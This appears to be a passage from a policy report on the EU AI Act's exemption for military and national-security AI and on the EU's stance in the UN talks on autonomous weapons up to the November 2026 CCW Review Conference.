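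Under the Act, a product sold for both purposes must comply. That settles the developer's position, but a government can still describe a particular operation as national security. In the case of the borrowed drone software, ministers could claim that a hostile neighbour was organising the border crossings. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could justify AI surveillance of climate protests in the same way. Under the Commission's guidelines, a protest would have to threaten the state itself to justify this, so the warning overstates what the text permits, though it is more plausible as a prediction of what some governments might try.

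Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much protection remains. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told the same journalists that an exception from the AI Act does not make a practice lawful, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied that oversight mostly begins after the violation. Her point carries more weight for secret surveillance, since people rarely complain about what they do not know is happening.

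ECNL also worried that the exclusion would encourage governments and suppliers to label systems as national security tools, and that a system banned by the Act could return "for the exclusive purpose of national security". It cited Pegasus, spyware nominally made for national security but allegedly also used by police, with serious abuses. ECNL and its allies, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations by military forces and judging whether each national security exemption was necessary and proportionate. Lawmakers adopted neither proposal.

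Vogiatzoglou is less worried about the incentive, because a company that labels its product "national security only" gives up its police and civilian customers. To serve both markets, it would have to build one version that complies with the Act and another that does not, which might not be profitable. This argument is convincing for a face-recognition company with many kinds of customer, but less so for a spyware company, which may need only a few intelligence agencies as customers to stay in business. But a spyware company that also sold to the police would lose the exemption.

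### Military AI in civilian hands

An exempt system has never gone through the checks that a civilian one needs. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argues that checking it only when it enters civilian use is too late, because by then regulators cannot fully examine how developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that systems trained under military conditions may fail EU standards when repurposed. Besliu names European Defence Fund projects as one possible source of such technology.

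Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argues that military AI does have rules, because procurement, certification and operational standards are in practice mandatory. But an army is likely to test whether the software can find a vehicle in fog, and less likely to test whether it mistakes dark-skinned travellers for one another more often than light-skinned ones. Recital 24 in principle addresses this if the army passes the system to a border force, because the force may not use it without showing that it complies with the Act. How well this works will depend on whether anyone outside the army learns of the transfer.

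### The governments' case

The governments mainly argue that the EU has no authority over defence. The AI Act is largely an internal-market law, meant to let companies sell AI across the EU under one set of rules, and the member states never gave the EU control of their armies or intelligence services. The governments also want to protect secrets. Denmark did not want any duty to supply information that could harm national security, and an enemy could learn a good deal from a targeting system's technical file about how to deceive it.

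These are good reasons for leaving the conduct of war out of the Act, but weaker ones for exempting every supplier. The EU already has a directive on how governments buy military equipment, and grants from its defence fund carry a condition on autonomous weapons. Lawmakers could have required suppliers to keep records that only defence ministries would see.

The recital's claim that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI is partly right. The laws of war apply whatever software an army uses, and a commander can go to prison for breaking them, while the AI Act relies on fines. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and the law does not prescribe how to test software or what records to keep. No treaty on autonomous weapons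 sets such requirements either. The claim is weaker still for "other AI systems" in military activities. If recruitment counts as a military purpose, which the Act leaves open, an army could buy software to screen applicants without following the Act's rules for civilian employers, and the laws of war do not cover hiring.

### The Act in December 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a reform known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. It became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the resulting timetable:

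| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as policing, border management and hiring | 2 December 2027 (before the reform: 2 August 2026) |
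| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (before the reform: 2 August 2027) |

The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the defence exclusion in Article 2(3). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change to the Act, shows edits to neighbouring paragraphs of Article 2 but none to this one.

The delay does affect systems that move out of military use. Border police who borrow the army's drone software in December 2026 must respect the Act's bans and data protection law, but the high-risk duties will not apply for another year. High-risk systems for public authorities that are already on the market when those duties begin have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Enforcement has been slow even where the rules apply. About a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red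 Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them.

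## The EU at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2018 to November 2026

Recital 24 of the AI Act leaves the regulation of AI in the use of lethal force to international law. Governments have discussed in Geneva for more than a decade whether to write a treaty on autonomous weapons. The EU speaks in these talks but is not a party to the convention under which they take place.

### An observer without a vote

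The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since the first review conference in 1995, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold covers the talks for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules. All 27 member states are parties and each can block a decision, but the EU itself can neither vote nor block.

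The 27 member governments agree on an EU statement beforehand, so it shows how far the most reluctant of them will go. It has no legal force, and members can still ask for more. The EU is an observer, and observers speak last. On 7 September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, Austria, Germany and others endorsed the EU's statement before it was delivered. The EU's turn came at the end of the morning. According to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), the chair asked the EU delegate to finish because the five minutes were up, just after the delegate had mentioned the EU's financial support for the UN's disarmament office, €1.3 million over three years.

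### From "should" to "must"

The European Union's *Group of Governmental Experts Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018), the first text in this series, dates from April, five months before Parliament called for a ban. EU diplomats told the experts that humans "should make the decisions" on the use of lethal force, exert "sufficient control" over their weapons and remain accountable. They wanted a preliminary working definition that excluded automated and remotely operated systems. They also said twice that fully autonomous lethal weapons "do not exist yet", which made the matter less urgent.

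By March 2022 the EU had changed "should" to "must". The European Union's *EU lines to take* (2022) said that human beings "must make the decisions" on lethal force and exert control over the weapons they use. It dropped the word "sufficient" and the claim that the weapons did not exist. This was the EU's strongest wording on who decides, although it left open whether launching a weapon like Harpy counts as making the decision.

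The EU said this two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, at a session that had lost two days to a procedural dispute. The experts met only informally, and the EU complained that this kept official views off the record.

### The two-tier approach

At the second session of 2022, the EU kept the word "must" and proposed a two-tier structure for possible rules. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war, and regulate the rest. A drone that attacks anyone carrying a long object, because its software cannot distinguish a rifle from a shovel, would be prohibited. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles at sea would be lawful within limits.

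The EU committed itself to less than the name of the approach suggests. In its *EU Lines to Take* for that session, it supported a "distinction" between the two groups and wanted the experts to mention the approach in their report, but it did not say that states should prohibit the first group or regulate the second.

It is also unclear how much the prohibition would add, since using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers is already illegal. A treaty could still help by naming such weapons and banning their development, so that states could act before an unlawful attack. But most of the new law would probably come from the second tier, for example from limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate and what it may target. The EU's statements do not propose any such limits.

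### "Context-appropriate" control

In November 2024 the EU supported the two-tier approach outright, but it no longer demanded that humans make the decisions on lethal force. The European Union's *CCW Conference 2024* (2024) instead required that "appropriate levels of human control" be retained over lethal autonomous weapons.

In 2025 the EU's standard was "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase appears in the European Union's *Statement on Conventional Weapons*, delivered to a committee of the UN General Assembly that year, and in a paper for the CCW's annual meeting in November (European Union, 2025). Norway, Ukraine and six other countries co-sponsored the paper.

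Under this standard, the control required depends on the situation. A navy that sends an autonomous drone against warships in an empty stretch of sea might exercise enough judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Over a city, where a school bus may drive past an army truck, those choices would hardly be enough, and an operator might have to approve each attack. The flexibility makes sense because the risk to civilians differs between the two cases. But the phrase sets no minimum, so a government could argue that in its context the decision to launch was all the control it needed.

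This wording is weaker than the EU's 2022 wording and the meaningful human control that Parliament wants, because "control over LAWS" assumes that armies will have weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. But the other governments might accept the new wording. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the experts' draft used almost the same phrase for systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention.

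In 2024 the EU wanted the experts to finish "preferably before the end of 2025", but in 2025 it expected "concrete results by the end of 2026". The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

The experts finished in 2026. On 4 September they adopted by consensus a set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", which means without saying whether the instrument would be binding. India's ambassador pointed out that they had agreed on a working description of the weapons for the first time and had built the elements around the two-tier approach. The EU had asked for a working definition in 2018 and had supported the two tiers since 2022, so it got two things it wanted. Many other states wanted them too, which makes the EU's influence hard to isolate.

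The working description also casts doubt on the EU's 2018 statement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as drafted that December, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Harpy seems to fit this description, and it existed long before 2018.

On 7 September 2026 the EU called the elements "an important milestone" and promised to build on them. It did not ask for negotiations, and it has not asked for a legally binding instrument in any of its statements or papers from April 2018 onwards. It came closest in its 2025 General Assembly statement, where it said that the two-tier approach "offers a path" to the weapons' "possible prohibition and regulation". In that statement the EU, too, left the nature of the instrument open.

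### Where the member states differ

PAX (2019) found that all European states accepted that there is a limit to how much autonomy weapons should have, and that they seemed to agree on human control as the central element. European governments differ on whether to turn this into binding law, and how soon.

By 2022, EU members were submitting papers in separate groups. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden submitted a joint paper with Norway (UNIDIR, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta signed a different one (Argentina and others, 2022). In 2025, ten EU members, including France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, submitted a paper with Norway on the "human element" in the use of these weapons. Czechia submitted its own paper (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from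 the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025).

A November 2025 paper shows more clearly who wanted negotiations (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025). In it, 42 parties to the CCW declared the experts' draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and said they were ready to begin. Fifteen were EU members: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. Hungary had joined only that month, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

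Twelve EU members did not sign the paper: Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. The Dutch absence may not mean much, since a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, was chairing the expert group and had to appear neutral. For Poland and the Baltic states, the most likely reason is fear of Russia. Al-Monitor mentions that European states had recently left the treaty banning landmines because of Russian threats, and governments that want landmines back are unlikely to give up newer weapons readily. But fear of Russia does not fully explain who signed, because Finland, which has a long border with Russia, did sign.

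The positions of France and Germany are the hardest to classify, because the documents cited here show them supporting negotiations but leaving open whether the result should be legally binding. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* presents them as agreeing that draft rules on "killer robots" are ready to negotiate. That is correct, but readers could easily mistake it for support for a treaty. The paper they signed calls for negotiations on "an instrument" and does not say that it must be binding. In 2026 they joined Belgium and Singapore in a paper on the options open to the Review Conference. Belgium told the preparatory meeting that it did not advocate any particular outcome. At the same meeting France hoped for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument", and Germany looked forward to "moving on", without naming a legal form. (The French quotation comes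 from a machine transcript of an interpreter, so "discuss" may not match the original wording.)

Austria and Ireland went further that day. Austria called a negotiating mandate "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative". Ireland had wanted a more ambitious text from the experts, but thought negotiations were overdue. In October, Austria, Ireland and Belgium joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing a new CCW protocol, which would bind the states that ratified it. According to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), the plan was to hold 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027 and have a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. The proposal set out no prohibitions of its own and would have built on the elements agreed in September.

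### Votes at the General Assembly

The General Assembly in New York can adopt resolutions by majority, so Russia cannot block them, but they do not bind states. Each EU government casts its own vote.

Austria introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons with 43 co-sponsors, and 152 states voted for it on 22 December 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024). A second resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The EU's statement that autumn only "notes" these consultations and calls the CCW the relevant forum. A 2025 draft resolution published by the United Nations called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). These totals show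 wide support for the talks but do not prove that the EU was united, since 30 of the UN's 193 members did not vote for the latest resolution.

### The dispute over when the EU may speak

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' work. The week before, Russia had stalled two smaller CCW meetings over the rights of observers. It wanted all observers to speak in a single segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". Russia also wanted the segment to stop if any state reported a breach.

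The conditions would have covered campaigners as well, but Løvold writes that Russia was aiming at the EU, which had often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. The paper of November 2025 has a long paragraph on the war, but the EU's statement of 7 September 2026 did not mention Russia or Ukraine. Russia had agreed to that meeting's rules only on the understanding that observers would make no accusations, so the EU may have held back to keep the talks going.

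The EU did not accept the same terms in November. Ireland, which held the presidency of the Council of the EU, said they would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other members argued that letting one delegation end the segment would "upend the powers" of the conference president. The United States also objected to the terms, though it opposed Russia on little else that month.

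The EU had little at stake in practice, because its 27 members could each have read out the same text. The delay mattered more. Both smaller meetings ended without adopting an agenda, and Russia blocked the agenda at the Review Conference too, on the Monday.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The main text before the conference was a compromise by Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee on autonomous weapons. It kept the idea of a binding protocol but allowed until 2028, a year longer than Austria, Belgium, Ireland and their partners had proposed. A clear majority supported it early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened to it behind closed doors:

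| Time | What states would do under the draft |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
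| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The majority made most of its concessions to bring in Russia and the United States, and Russia then rejected the 2:00 version as well.

The change of verb may be the least important of the losses, though it attracted the most attention. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which Russia itself had proposed, and this led to a binding treaty. The change from "protocol" to "instrument" is more serious, because an instrument can be a political declaration. The final text also no longer commits states to prohibit or restrict anything.

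Under the mandate, the experts are due to meet in March and August 2027, and states aim to have an instrument by 2028. States could still adopt it as a binding protocol, but only if every party agrees.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News. Reuters ran a similarly hopeful headline, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Critics saw mostly delay. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed that it was enough to "just talk about the issue".

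Tegmark's remark is a little unfair. The expert group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", as its chair recalled in a speech published by the United Nations (2026). The new mandate, which Russia and the United States have both accepted, is to produce the instrument itself. But the critics are right on the main point. The states that wanted a binding treaty had a majority and did not get even a commitment to negotiate one, and each opponent can use the same veto again in 2028.

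Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate it outside the CCW. The Norwegian Red Cross had already urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, modelled on the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated without the consent of the largest military powers. Austria or Ireland could join such a process on its own. The EU could support it only if all 27 governments dropped their agreed position that the CCW is the relevant forum.
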